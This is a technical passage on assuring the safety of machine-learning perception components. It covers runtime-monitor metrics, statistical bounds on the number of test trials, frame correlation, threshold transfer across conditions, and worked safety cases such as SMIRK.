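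A team can make coverage more useful by requiring a minimum number of images for each combination and having someone outside the project review the list of conditions. Label accuracy and the reality gap still need separate checks, like those used for the train's track detector.

### Metrics for runtime monitors

When Sahu and Carlan added a monitor that rejected unfamiliar inputs, the component missed only 7.9% of stop signs in the snowy images the monitor accepted. That figure is incomplete without the number of rejected images, because a monitor that accepted only the easiest images could also produce a low miss rate.

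Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, define three metrics that show this trade-off. Safety gain is the benefit from using the monitor, residual hazard is the danger that remains, and availability cost is the loss of useful operation. The developers must first state their safety assumptions, such as what the system does after a rejection. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* uses the same three metrics for a monitor in a car.

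Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, apply them to a camera system that finds the runway as an aircraft lands. In their simplified version, each metric is a share of all test images:

- Safety gain: the detector was wrong and the monitor rejected the image.
- Residual hazard: the detector was wrong and the monitor accepted the image.
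- Availability cost: the detector was right and the monitor rejected the image.

They tested three monitors on 2,212 synthetic images of 79 runways. One checks whether the aircraft's position and angle lie within the ODD, another looks for images with unusual brightness, colour or detail, and the third looks for unusual signals inside the neural network. The last column of the table below follows from the other three columns.

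| Monitors | Safety gain | Residual hazard | Availability cost | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.202 | 0 | 20.2% |
| Position and angle | 0.046 | 0.156 | 0.159 | 19.6% |
| Unusual images | 0.041 | 0.161 | 0.150 | 19.9% |
| Unusual internal signals | 0.040 | 0.162 | 0.066 | 18.1% |
| All three | 0.097 | 0.105 | 0.311 | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors cut the residual hazard almost in half, but they rejected 41% of all images to do so. They caught 48% of the errors, whereas rejecting 41% of images at random would have caught 41%. When the system accepted an image, its answer was only slightly more likely to be right than without the monitors. A safety case should therefore compare a monitor's safety gain with that of random rejection at the same rate.

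The position monitor is supposed to reject images outside the ODD even when the detector is right, so part of the loss of availability is intentional. Dario and colleagues still consider the availability too low for a safety-critical system.

The results also varied greatly by problem class. With the strongest random noise, the detector was wrong on 81.6% of images. The monitor for unusual images rejected every image, so there was no residual hazard, but the system was unusable. With a medium level of frosted blur, the detector was wrong on 38.6% of images, and the same monitor caught fewer than a sixth of those errors.

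These metrics treat each image separately, although an aircraft takes many images of the runway during a landing. Ten rejections in a row could force the pilot to abandon the approach, while ten scattered ones might not matter. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) describes a more realistic method, in which developers run the same simulated scenarios with and without the monitor. They can then count the dangerous events the monitor prevented and its unnecessary interventions.

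### Matching metrics to subgoals

No metric in the table below is sufficient alone, and each needs a separate value for every problem class.

| Subgoal | Suitable metrics | Known failings |
|---|---|---|
| The component finds obstacles in time | Share of approaches with a detection before the braking distance; distance by which it has found *X*% of obstacles | Reporting obstacles everywhere gives a perfect score; the required distance changes with speed and surface |
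| It does not cause needless braking | False emergency stops per hour; FSR | Low hourly rates take very long tests to confirm; FSR can rank long, gentle braking above short, hard braking |
| It does not place obstacles too far away | USC; EC-IoU | Boxes that are much too close can pass USC; neither metric covers errors in speed |
| It avoids the most harmful misses | MDR; the object score from EPSM | MDR depends on the collision filter; EPSM's verbal bands can understate the danger |
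| Its confidence scores are reliable | Difference between stated confidence and the actual share of correct detections | Missed objects have no score; a useless model can be well calibrated |
| The test data cover the ODD | *k*-projection coverage with a minimum number of images per combination | Conditions missing from the list do not lower the value |
| The tests exercise the network's internal behaviour | Neuron coverage, only as a way to find new tests | No known sufficient level; unrealistic images can raise it |
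| The monitor catches dangerous errors | Safety gain, residual hazard and availability cost, compared with random rejection | Rejecting everything removes the hazard along with the function; separate images do not represent a whole journey |

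## How much evidence each class needs

A subgoal covers everything the component will meet in use, but its metric is measured only on a test set. Suppose a train's obstacle detector is tested on 100 obstacles and finds them all. Its measured miss rate is zero, yet a detector that misses 1% of obstacles would also find all 100 in 37% of such tests. The team has to know how often an inadequate detector would do just as well before it treats the result as evidence.

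### Trials without a failure

Let α be the allowed failure rate and *n* the number of independent trials. A component whose true failure rate is α or higher gets through all *n* trials without a failure with a probability of at most (1 − α)ⁿ. The team chooses δ, the chance it will accept of passing such a component, and needs (1 − α)ⁿ ≤ δ. Taking logarithms gives the zero-failure bound:

*n* ≥ ln δ / ln(1 − α)

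For the 1% limit that Thomas and Conrad report for the train and a δ of 5% (95% confidence), the test needs 299 trials. At this confidence, *n* is about 3/α for small limits. The 5% is the chance that a detector right at the limit would pass the test, not the probability that a detector that has passed is unsafe.

A trial here is an encounter with an obstacle. Regional trains rarely meet one, so safe.trAIn (2025) treats the 1% as a limit on 1 − recall and calculates recall on a set of scenarios with known correct answers.

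The limits for clear weather, rain and fog from the earlier 1% budget need these numbers of failure-free trials:

| Condition | Allowed miss rate | Trials, 5% error chance in each class | Trials, 5% shared among the classes | Obstacles met in ordinary service to collect the shared number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0.5% | 598 | 817 | About 1,020 |
| Rain | 2% | 149 | 203 | About 1,350 |
| Fog | 6% | 49 | 67 | About 1,340 |
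| Total | | 796 | 1,087 | |

If each of three tests has a 5% chance of passing an inadequate detector, the chance of at least one wrong pass can reach about 14%. Dividing the 5% by three keeps the total within 5%. Gottschalk and colleagues use the same correction for redundant subsystems. A team that will approve the train only if all three classes pass can keep 5% for each, because a class above its limit would still have only a 5% chance of passing its own test. The team needs to divide the 5% when it may approve the classes one at a time, for example by allowing the train to run in clear weather first.

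Fog has the most lenient limit and needs the fewest trials, but only 5% of obstacles appear in fog. A train in ordinary service would have to meet about 1,340 obstacles before the team could expect 67 in fog.

Each miss a team allows adds many trials to the test. At 95% confidence, a team testing the 1% limit needs 473 trials if it allows one miss and 628 if it allows two. For a 5% limit at 90% confidence, *CORE-RL* (2026), a study of learned control policies, gives 45 trials with no failures, 77 with one, 105 with two and 132 with three. The team has to fix the allowed number of failures before the test. If it keeps adding trials after each miss until the result looks good, the chance of passing an inadequate detector rises above 5%.

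A test that allows no failures will also often reject good detectors. A detector that misses 0.5% of obstacles, half the limit, would complete 299 trials without a miss only 22% of the time. To have an 80% chance of passing, it would need a miss rate of about 0.075%, roughly a thirteenth of the limit. *Self-driving car safety quantification via component-level analysis* (2020) therefore calculates how many samples give a component with a particular failure rate at least an 80% chance of passing.

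In a larger test, a component can fail some cases and still pass. For their stop-sign detector, Kläs and colleagues assume 100,000 test images and require 99.99% confidence that the miss rate is below 0.2%. A detector at that limit would miss about 200 signs, and theirs passes if it misses fewer than 149.

### Finer divisions and rarer failures

Every new class needs its own trials. Supporting a 1% limit on the failure rate in each of the 252 camera situations that Shahbeigi and colleagues list would take about 75,000 failure-free trials in total, or about 214,000 if the 5% error chance were divided among the situations. In the rail-yard simulation by Schäfer and Cichon, 56 runs over four track sections average 14 per section. Even if all 14 were successes on randomly drawn cases, they would support no limit below about 19%. The runs were useful for finding faults, which takes far fewer tests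 than demonstrating a low failure rate.

The number of trials needed depends much more on the limit than on the confidence level. Going from 95% to 99.99% confidence roughly triples the number of trials, but a limit ten times lower needs ten times as many. The vehicle limit in the lane-marking study, 10⁻⁸ failures per hour, would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure. A fleet of 1,000 cars driving day and night would need 34 years, and nobody could change the software in that time. *A Review of Testing Object-Based Environment Perception for Safe Automated Driving* (2021) cites similar figures from two publications, about 10⁹ hours without a safety-critical failure in one and 10⁷ hours between perception failures in the other.

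Gottschalk and colleagues calculated how many labelled images such a target would require. Their most lenient limit was one fatal perception error per 5 billion kilometres. Testing it with one labelled frame every 10 metres, and a factor of 3 for statistical evidence, would take 1.5 trillion frames. At five minutes' work per frame and the German minimum wage, the labels would cost 1.16 trillion euros, a third of Germany's economic output in 2019.

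Developers therefore cannot demonstrate such targets directly. They can test parts of the system against more lenient limits and reason about how the parts combine. If a system fails only when two independent channels both fail, a limit of one failure in 100 million demands becomes one in 10,000 for each channel, which about 37,000 failure-free trials per channel are enough to demonstrate. But the earlier measurements of shared misses make independence a poor assumption, and testing joint failures directly would again take 300 million trials.

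In *A Stochastic Approach to Classification Error Estimates in Convolutional Neural Networks*, Peleska, Brüning and colleagues (2023) combine redundancy with statistical tests for a driverless freight train. They divide the possible images into classes according to how the network processes them, then use these classes to estimate the remaining error probability and an upper limit for it. Images that look alike to people could fall into different classes if the network processes them differently. Getting from the error estimate to a hazard rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour still depends on channels that fail independently.

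### Why frames are not separate trials

The zero-failure bound assumes that every trial is a random draw from its class and independent of the others. Both assumptions are hard to satisfy with images.

*Statistical Challenges with Dataset Construction* (2024) concludes that collecting a random sample of images is generally infeasible. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* requires test cases to appear in the same proportions as in operation. Separate limits for each class account for the mix between classes, but the mix within a class can still be wrong. For example, a sample of foggy scenes could include too few at night. Burton argues more generally that a learned component's failures are not equally likely across its inputs, so a pass rate means little unless the team can justify how it selected the test inputs.

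Neighbouring frames are not independent because they show nearly the same thing. Suppose a team records approaches to ten obstacles, with 30 frames each, and the detector finds the obstacle in all 300 frames. The team has only ten independent trials, which support a limit of 26%, whereas 300 independent trials would satisfy the 1% limit. For example, suppose the detector never finds grey slabs, which make up 10% of the obstacles on the line. There is a 35% chance that none of the ten obstacles is a grey slab. With 300 different obstacles, the chance would be practically zero.

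The cause of an error affects how strongly errors in different frames are correlated. Salay and colleagues treat position errors caused by rain or snow as independent from frame to frame, but not those caused by an oncoming car's reflective surface, because that surface stays the same throughout the encounter. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, describe other reasons why failures cluster. A vehicle can enter difficult conditions and stay in them for some time, and one failure can corrupt the software's internal state, which makes another more likely.

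Successes cluster for similar reasons. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) calculates the lowest confidence that an assessor's prior beliefs and the test results could justify. If the assessor is certain that the trials are independent, every further success raises this confidence. If the assessor has some doubt about independence, the confidence in the paper's example rises at first but eventually falls towards zero, because a very long run without a failure may only mean that the conditions stayed easy.

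Counting the whole recording as one trial is safer. This suits a metric such as the share of approaches with a detection before the braking distance, because each approach already gives one success or failure. *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics* (Farooq et al., 2026) uses recorded trajectories as the unit in its main comparisons for the same reason, and acknowledges having far fewer unsafe events than frames.

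Gottschalk and colleagues assume, more generously, that little correlation remains once a car has driven 10 metres. This may be reasonable for estimating cost, but it is too generous for a safety case, because 10 metres later the car is usually in the same rain and often approaching the same pedestrian.

#### Studies that count every object

Counting each object as a separate trial can overstate the evidence, even if the images are unrelated, because people in the same image share its fog, lighting and camera condition. Herd and colleagues count each of the 24,650 people in their images as a trial, though they note that failures may cluster, for example among people in dark clothing at night. For fog at dawn or dusk, where they have 22 people, their formula gives an uncertainty of 0.083. If those 22 people appeared in only eight images and each image counted as one trial, the uncertainty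 would be 0.2. The estimate was already uncertain, and the published figure may understate how uncertain it is.

*A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments* (2026) applies the same kind of calculation to a traffic-cone detector. From 2,334 detections and 106 misses, it derives a recall of 95.66% with an uncertainty of 0.0008. It then adds uncertainty by hand because the quality of the data is unknown, which is sensible, but the amount is a matter of judgement. If the cones came from 40 recordings, counting recordings instead of individual cones would by itself raise the uncertainty to about 0.05.

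The stop-sign example depends just as much on what counts as a trial. If the 100,000 images showed 5,000 signs, with 20 images of each, the team would have only 5,000 trials. To show a 0.2% limit at 99.99% confidence, it could allow no missed signs.

### Does a target met in one condition hold in another?

A team with plenty of data for clear weather but little for rain may hope that a result for clear weather also holds in rain. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (Patel and Jung, 2026) develops a test for this and applies it to detectors that find cars in lidar data.

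Each detector is an ensemble of four PointPillars networks, trained from different random starting points. It reports a car only if at least three of the four detect one. Two indicators measure each detection's uncertainty. The spatial indicator rises when the networks' bounding boxes differ more in position and size, and the existence indicator rises when their confidence scores for the car are lower. The system rejects any detection whose uncertainty exceeds a threshold and passes the others to the path planner.

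The metric is the false acceptance proportion: the share of wrong detections among the accepted ones in each frame, averaged over all frames. The target is to keep it below a limit α. Patel and Jung select a threshold on data from one condition, using a statistical method that keeps the chance of choosing one above the limit to 5%. They then apply the same threshold to another condition and calculate a 95% confidence interval for the proportion there. The applicability test has three outcomes:

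- Applicable: the whole interval lies at or below the limit, so the target holds in the new condition.
- Not applicable: the whole interval lies above the limit.
- Not determined: the interval includes the limit, so the data do not settle the question.

Sometimes the test cannot start because no threshold meets the limit, even in the first condition. At a 1% limit, selecting a threshold requires at least 299 independent units without a wrong detection. Testing that threshold requires another 368. This number is larger because each end of the interval has only a 2.5% chance of error.

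#### Results by frame and by sequence

Patel and Jung used validation data from two public collections, KITTI (3,769 frames from 45 drives) and nuScenes (6,019 frames from 150 scenes of about 20 seconds). They transferred thresholds in both directions between near and far cars, between clear weather and rain, and between the two collections. Transferring between collections also changes the detector, because each collection had its own ensemble. They fixed target limits of 1%, 0.1% and 0.01% in advance, along with exploratory limits of 5% and 10%, and repeated everything with five random divisions of the data.

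No condition had enough frames to select a threshold at a limit of 0.1% or 0.01%. For the other three limits, counting frames gave a definite answer in 168 of 240 cases, but counting recorded sequences did so in only 5.

| | Each frame counts as a unit | Each recorded sequence counts as a unit |
|---|---|---|
| Definite outcomes | 168 of 240 | 5 of 240 |
| At the 1% limit | Spatial threshold from nuScenes not applicable on KITTI in all five divisions; some distance transfers not applicable in one or three | No threshold selected |
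| At the 10% limit | Transfers into far distance and into rain not applicable for at least one indicator, in at least four divisions | All five definite outcomes, each of them "applicable" |

A safety case should use the sequence results, because frames from one scene show the same cars on the same road. The 150 nuScenes scenes are too few even to select a threshold at the 1% limit. Rain has only 9 to 12 scenes in each part of the data. Twelve scenes with no wrong detections would support a limit of about 22%.

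The absence of any "not applicable" outcome when counting by sequence is therefore not reassuring. Patel and Jung checked whether the frame results came from splitting scenes between the selection and test data by keeping whole scenes together while still counting frames. The transfers that had failed in at least four of the five divisions did so again. The frame results give good reason to suspect that thresholds do not carry over to far distance and rain, but their stated error probability is not reliable.

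#### How many correct detections the threshold costs

At the 1% limit, transferred thresholds with an "applicable" outcome accepted at most 29% of the correct detections, and some accepted almost none. A frame with no accepted detections counts as having no wrong ones, so a threshold can meet the target by rejecting nearly everything. Thresholds that Patel and Jung selected in the new condition itself did little better, with a median of at most 33%.

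These losses add to the cars that the ensembles never reported. On nuScenes, where the networks had finished only about half of their planned training, the detections matched just 39.8% of the labelled cars before any rejection. Patel and Jung therefore want every "applicable" result to include the share of correct detections that remains, and want a second target for missed objects.

#### Why AUROC did not reveal the change in rain

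Researchers often judge an uncertainty indicator by AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong detection has a higher uncertainty than a randomly chosen correct one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The table gives the AUROC for four transfers that exceeded a limit when Patel and Jung counted frames. The rain row uses the existence indicator, and the other rows use the spatial indicator.

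| Transfer | AUROC before and after | Share of wrong detections before any rejection |
|---|---|---|
| Near to far, KITTI | 0.915 → 0.845 | 34% → 76% |
| Near to far, nuScenes | 0.729 → 0.655 | 19% → 51% |
| Clear to rain, nuScenes | 0.844 → 0.856 | 33% → 42% |
| nuScenes to KITTI | 0.749 → 0.905 | 35% → 55% |

In rain, AUROC rose slightly while the false acceptance proportion almost doubled, from 9% to 17%. This can happen because AUROC depends only on how well the indicator separates wrong detections from correct ones, not on how many are wrong. If a threshold accepts 80% of correct detections and 10% of wrong ones, then from 100 correct and 50 wrong detections it accepts 80 correct and 5 wrong, so 6% of the accepted detections are wrong. With 100 wrong detections instead of 50, it accepts 10 wrong ones, and the share rises to 11% at the same AUROC.

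Rain also spread the wrong detections differently over the frames, which further raised the average per frame. Part of the difference between the two collections came from a shift in scale. The spatial indicator gave lower values on KITTI, so the old threshold let more wrong detections through, even though the indicator separated wrong detections from correct ones better there.

The finding about AUROC follows from how AUROC is defined, so it should hold for other detectors. The size of the effect in rain is less certain because it was estimated from 24 scenes, which also differ from the clear-weather scenes in location and traffic. The rain transfers also exceeded only the exploratory limits.

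### What to do when a class has too little data

The team can reduce the number of trials by merging classes. Rain and fog together account for 20% of the train's demands and 0.6 percentage points of its 1% failure budget, so a single "bad weather" class would have a limit of 3%. Demonstrating this at 95% confidence would take 99 failure-free trials, compared with 198 for the two separate classes. But three quarters of those 99 trials would be in rain, and a detector that missed 10% of obstacles in fog could still meet the limit if it missed no more than about 0.7% in rain. Merging is justified only if the team has reason to expect similar failure rates in both conditions, and it lacks the data that could confirm this.

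Targeted recording avoids that problem. A team that goes out on foggy days could collect its 67 obstacles in fog without waiting for 1,340 ordinary encounters. As Patel and Jung point out, this changes the mix of conditions in the data, so the test no longer gives the overall failure rate directly. The team has to weight each class's failure rate by how often that class occurs in operation. The recordings should also come from different days and places, because 67 obstacles in one fog bank are not 67 independent trials. People then have to label the images, which Gottschalk and colleagues estimate takes 5 to 90 minutes per image.

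Simulation makes it easy to run many trials, including ones too dangerous to stage. However, more runs only improve the estimate of the failure rate in the simulator. They don't resolve the gap between synthetic and real data. *On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) finds that statistical methods for scenario-based tests are still largely unexplored. It proposes a measure of how faithfully synthetic data reproduce real risk, as a first step towards using simulated results in a safety argument. Until a team can show how its own simulator's results relate to real risk, it should use simulated trials to find weaknesses and not include them in its trial count.

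Shadow mode provides real field data, and Herd and colleagues designed CUBICS partly to incorporate such data as they arrive. But the data arrive in their natural proportions, so rare classes fill up slowly. At two demands a day, the rate that Gleirscher and colleagues assume for a freight train, a single train would need almost two years to encounter 1,350 obstacles. A fleet would be faster, but a major software update in the meantime would weaken the case for counting the older trials.

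Someone also has to determine what the right output would have been. Salako and Muhammad suggest comparing each output with what happened next, which works only if nobody intervened. If a driver braked, analysts have to reconstruct what would have happened otherwise, and the answer depends on their model. The logs must also record whether each failure was a miss or a false alarm. In one of Salako and Muhammad's examples, an assessor who knows only that one failure occurred would require about a thousandth as many further failure-free trials as one who knows the failure's type.

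If none of this produces enough trials, the team can remove the class from the operational design domain. Patel and Jung recommend treating a condition as unverified when the outcome is "not determined", which would keep the train out of fog until the data exist. The operator then loses service on foggy days. The train also has to recognise fog reliably, and the team has to include any failures to do so in the risk budget, because passengers would then depend on a detector that nobody has shown to work in fog.

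## Assembling the argument and judging it

Once each class has a target and enough evidence, the team still has to show that the separate results together support a claim about the whole component. Passing every test isn't enough, because the tests may not cover everything important.

### From problem classes to one claim

Suppose the top claim for the train's obstacle detector is that it misses at most 1% of the obstacles in its ODD, where a miss includes any detection that comes too late for the train to stop. The strategy is to divide the obstacles by weather. Five claims then support the top claim:

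- In clear weather, the detector misses at most 0.45% of obstacles.
- In rain, it misses at most 1.8%.
- In fog, it misses at most 5.4%.
- At most 0.1% of obstacles appear in conditions outside these three classes.
- Of the rest, about 80% appear in clear weather, 15% in rain and 5% in fog, so the limits and the reserve for unlisted conditions add up to 1%.

Tests of the detector can support the claims about miss rates. The claim that the division into classes is complete needs other evidence, such as a comparison of the classes with the operational design domain (ODD), the list of excluded attributes, weather records for the line, and a search for failures that fit none of the classes. Without this claim, a team that forgot snow could meet every limit and still run trains with a detector that fails in snow. The argument also needs a separate claim about needless emergency stops.

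The fog branch begins with the subgoal that the detector misses at most 5.4% of obstacles in fog, with 95% confidence. Context boxes beside it define fog as visibility below a stated distance and give the train's speed. An assumption box contains the braking performance, and a justification box contains the calculation that led from 1% to 5.4%. Three smaller claims support the subgoal:

- The detector passed the test. The evidence is a report on 54 independent encounters with obstacles in fog, none of which it missed.
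- The encounters resemble those in operation. The evidence is a log of the dates, places, visibility readings and kinds of obstacle.
- The count of misses is correct. The evidence is an independent review of the labels and a check that no test footage also appears in the training data.

Known weaknesses of learned systems, such as inaccurate labels and leakage, enter the argument through this last claim.

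*Addressing uncertainty in the safety assurance of machine-learning* (Burton and Herd, 2023) describes a method for finding other places where a reader could doubt an argument. Engineers mark "assurance claim points" in the GSN diagram and write a separate confidence argument for each. A point can concern the context (is fog defined correctly?), the evidence (can the reader trust the test report?) or an inference (do the limits for each class guarantee 1% overall?). In each confidence argument, the engineers give grounds for believing the assertion, list the remaining doubts and explain why they are tolerable.

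### SMIRK, an openly published safety case

SMIRK is a pedestrian emergency-braking system that runs only in a driving simulator. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) published its code, its data and the complete safety case for its learned component. It is an early example, but unusually useful because anyone can check the results against the requirements.

When SMIRK's radar detects an object that the car would hit within four seconds, a YOLOv5 detector searches the camera image for a pedestrian. An anomaly detector then rejects anything that looks too different from the training data, and a set of rules removes impossible results, such as pedestrians in mid-air. If a detected pedestrian passes both checks, the car brakes with full force.

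The researchers deliberately kept the ODD small. The car drives on single-lane country roads in clear daylight, at up to 70 km/h and with no other traffic. There is at most one pedestrian, who stands still or moves in a straight line at a constant speed. Even so, they followed AMLAS through all six stages and produced 34 documents and other artefacts.

#### Requirements and results

The hazard analysis identified two hazards: missing a pedestrian, and "ghost braking" for something that is not a pedestrian. From each hazard, the team derived a safety requirement for the ML component, then refined the requirements into measurable limits. People who had not developed the model then tested it on 208,884 new images.

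| Measurement | Limit | Detector alone | With anomaly detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct detections within 80 m, as a share of images | At least 93% | 96.1% | 94.4% |
| Misses within 50 m, as a share of images | At most 7% | 0.18% | 3.2% |
| False positives per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.21% | 0.015% |
| Sequences of five images with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.13% | 2.3% |

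Borg and colleagues conclude that the component meets all its requirements. However, the written requirement allows more than one miss in at most 1% of sequences, while the published results use a limit of 3%. The component's rate of 2.3% meets the 3% limit but not the 1% limit. A reviewer would have to ask which limit is correct and where it came from.

The detector meets the limit on false positives only with the anomaly detector's help. Within 80 metres, the anomaly detector removed 307 false positives but added 2,762 misses. About half of the original false positives were badly fitting boxes around children, for whom braking would have been right. One reason to accept more misses, from the hazard analysis, is that the driver can still brake for a missed pedestrian but can do little about sudden needless braking. Developers should state in the safety case how many extra misses are worth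 accepting to avoid one instance of needless braking.

#### What the data slices reveal

The team also measured performance on eight slices of the data, chosen for technical reasons or for fairness. The table shows some of them, and its last column gives the share of pedestrians missed in each slice.

| Slice | Misses, detector alone | Misses with anomaly detector | Share missed with anomaly detector |
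|---|---|---|---|
| All pedestrians | 4,255 | 7,017 | 3.5% |
| Closer than 50 m | 165 | 2,927 | 3.4% |
| Partly outside the image | 165 | 226 | 21.9% |
| Men | 54 | 2,600 | 3.8% |
| Women | 74 | 87 | 0.1% |
| Children | 4,126 | 4,329 | 6.4% |

The increase for men is the most worrying result. The only man in these test images is a construction worker, while the men in the training images wear casual or business clothes. The anomaly detector probably rejected the worker because he looked unfamiliar. SMIRK keeps treating an object as an anomaly after rejecting it once, so a single wrong rejection can prevent braking for that person. SMIRK braked in all four main system tests with the construction worker, so the problem does not always occur. Borg and colleagues discuss the results for children and partly visible pedestrians but not this increase, although cars are especially likely to encounter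 road workers.

The results for children are less serious than they look, because 4,035 of the 4,329 misses occurred more than 80 metres away, beyond the range the requirements cover. Pedestrians partly outside the image are a clearer weakness. The detector missed more than a fifth of them, but they make up only about 0.5% of the pedestrians, so they barely affect the average. The team recorded this as a known weakness but set no limit for this group, so the result could not cause the component to fail the assessment.

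The slices leave gaps too. SMIRK must brake for a pedestrian who is standing still, and one of its data requirements calls for images of this, but the scripts that generated the images moved every pedestrian at 1 to 4 metres per second. Standing pedestrians appear only in the system tests, in 3 of the 25 main pedestrian scenarios. The test images also include only three different human figures, so the large number of images is weak evidence about how the detector handles differences between people.

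#### System tests and lessons

For the system tests, the team described pedestrian scenarios by six factors, such as distance, speed and crossing angle, which give 2,430 combinations. It selected 25 that together include every pair of values, and added 13 scenarios in which other objects cross the road. It then repeated the tests with random changes of up to 10%. SMIRK braked for every pedestrian and for none of the other objects.

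The car still hit the pedestrian in 2 of the 25 main scenarios. In one, the pedestrian started 15 metres away and braking reduced the car's speed from 11 to 3.1 m/s. In the other, the pedestrian started 20 metres away and ran towards the car, which was travelling at 16 m/s and hit them at 15.99 m/s. Both tests passed because they only required SMIRK to start braking. That is a reasonable test of the component, but the safety case for the whole car also needs a claim about collisions. That safety case should also explain why braking for about a second had almost no effect in the second crash.

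Borg and colleagues report that their simulated roads contained only what developers had put there. The pedestrian detector therefore learned to tell people from simple shapes such as cones and cubes, but not from the variety of objects on a real road. The anomaly detector did not work on whole images because the background hid small differences, so the team gave it only the area around the detected object. It was also unreliable at close range, so SMIRK uses it only for objects at least 10 metres away. Team members struggled with the idea that a correctly recognised pedestrian can count as a false positive if the bounding box fits badly, so the team used "ghost braking" for the hazard and kept "false positive" for the model's errors.

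### A stop-sign detector and a factory robot

Hawkins builds the argument for his stop-sign detector in five parts: the requirements from the vehicle, the requirements on the model, the data, the training and the verification. This makes it easy to trace a test back to the requirement it supports. But the example has less evidence than SMIRK and covers only one pass through a process that would normally take many.

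The fog tests show why the links between the parts need checking. The model must reach an mAP of 0.90 in every listed condition, including "high" fog. In tests with artificial haze, it did so up to a haze level of 0.5. The example does not specify which haze level corresponds to high fog, so a reader cannot tell whether the model meets the requirement. Hawkins also wants the detector to be at least as good as a competent human driver at spotting stop signs in fog, but gives no figure for human drivers. He suggests that if the model fell short, the team could restrict the vehicle to lighter fog.

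The data requirements are also more demanding than they first appear. They require samples of every viable combination of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obscuration and damage, and there could be up to 1,728 of these (4 × 4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3). The original collection had 43 classes of sign, so even one image of each class in each combination would take more than 74,000 images, and the collection had about 52,000. The team could exclude impossible combinations and add synthetic images, but it would need to show that the resulting dataset is complete.

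In *Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments*, Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl and colleagues (2026) apply the same standard's process outside road traffic. Their system uses three ceiling cameras to watch the area around a robot arm and must stop the arm when a person is present. The top requirement is that a forceful collision between the arm and a person is improbable. The team divided this requirement into subgoals. The ML component's subgoal is a sufficiently low miss rate, defined as fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour.

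The detector missed 1,897 of 7,532 people in a deliberately difficult test set, or about 25%. Kurzidem and colleagues calculate that combining nine consecutive frames would lower the miss rate enough, because 0.2518⁹ is about 4 × 10⁻⁶. They state that this works only if the frames are independent and the detector has no systematic weaknesses, but their examples show that it has some. A person who crouches to tie a shoe may look much the same to the detector in all nine frames.

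Even with independent frames, the calculation compares a probability for one group of frames with a limit per hour. It therefore works only if the system has to detect a person about once an hour. If people approached the robot 100 times an hour, each approach could have a failure probability of at most 10⁻⁷, and reaching that would take 12 frames. Waiting for more frames also gives the person time to move closer to the arm.

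The team grouped the detector's weaknesses into three problem classes:

| Problem class | Example | Proposed measure |
|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | A person carries a box that hides most of their body | Several cameras at different angles |
| Unusual poses | A person bends down to tie a shoe | Conventional motion detection alongside the learned detector |
| Unexpected appearance | A person wears a fire protection suit | More varied training images |

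These classes are more useful for improving the system than the overall miss rate, because each suggests a different remedy. The argument is still incomplete, since Kurzidem and colleagues don't report a miss rate or target for each class. The remedies also need testing. Motion detection, for example, could miss someone who has collapsed and is lying still. The researchers plan to evaluate the remedies in another round of development, and they would renegotiate the requirement if none worked.

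### Do the subgoals guarantee the goal?

An argument can look convincing and still have a missing step. Cheng, Schuster and Burton showed this in *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) by translating a short safety argument into formal logic and trying to prove its conclusion with a theorem prover.

The argument was about a detector whose boxes did not always cover the whole pedestrian. Under the proposed solution, the developers would measure how much each box in the training images had to grow to cover its label, then enlarge every box in operation by the largest width and height factors. In the example, this makes every box 1.9 times as wide and 1.2 times as high.

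The original argument had two supporting claims:

- The training data faithfully represent the ODD.
- In the training data, the enlarged boxes always cover the pedestrians' labels.

The conclusion was that the enlarged boxes cover the pedestrians throughout the ODD. The proof failed, because nothing in the argument connected the labels to the actual pedestrians. If an annotator had cut off a pedestrian's arm, a box could cover the whole label and still leave the arm outside. Cheng and colleagues therefore added two claims:

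- Every label in the training data contains the whole pedestrian.
- If A covers B and B covers C, then A covers C.

With these additions, the proof succeeded. The rule about covering is obvious to a person, but the claim about labels is a safety requirement that needs evidence. Formal logic revealed the gap because a theorem prover does not fill in missing steps as a sympathetic reader might.

A proof can be valid even if the claims it starts from are false. To keep the example simple, Cheng and colleagues assumed that whatever holds for the detector on all the training images also holds throughout the ODD. They call this condition extremely strong, and no realistic data set could guarantee it. The claim about the enlarged boxes is also false if the detector misses even one pedestrian in the training data, because that pedestrian has no box to enlarge. The method is therefore good for finding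 missing claims, but tests and reviews must still show that the claims are true.

A team could do the same check for the train without a theorem prover by writing out how the weather limits, the weather shares and the reserve add up to 1%.

### Calculating confidence in the argument

Some researchers want to go further and calculate how confident a reader should be in the top claim. The study by Cheng and colleagues shows a danger in methods that combine the confidence in each supporting claim into a single score. If a team were 100% confident in both claims of the original argument, such a method could give the conclusion a score of 100%, even though it did not follow from those claims.

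Cheng and colleagues therefore recommend treating a combined score as an upper bound. Suppose a team is 95% confident in each of the two original claims, and the claims are independent. Multiplying gives 90%. If the team is only 90% confident that the labels contain the whole pedestrian, adding that claim lowers the result to 81%. Each further missing claim the team discovers can lower the score again.

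#### A calculation with subjective logic

Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, propose a calculation that includes doubts about the steps between claims. Like CUBICS, it uses opinions made up of belief, disbelief and uncertainty. Every goal, assumption and piece of evidence in a GSN diagram receives an opinion. Each link between them receives two opinions, one on the conclusion if the supporting claim is true and one on the conclusion if that claim is false.

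The way to combine opinions depends on the strategy:

- If all the subgoals must hold, the method multiplies their opinions.
- If any one of them is enough, it uses the subjective-logic version of "or".
- If several independent sources support the same claim, it fuses them, which reduces the uncertainty.

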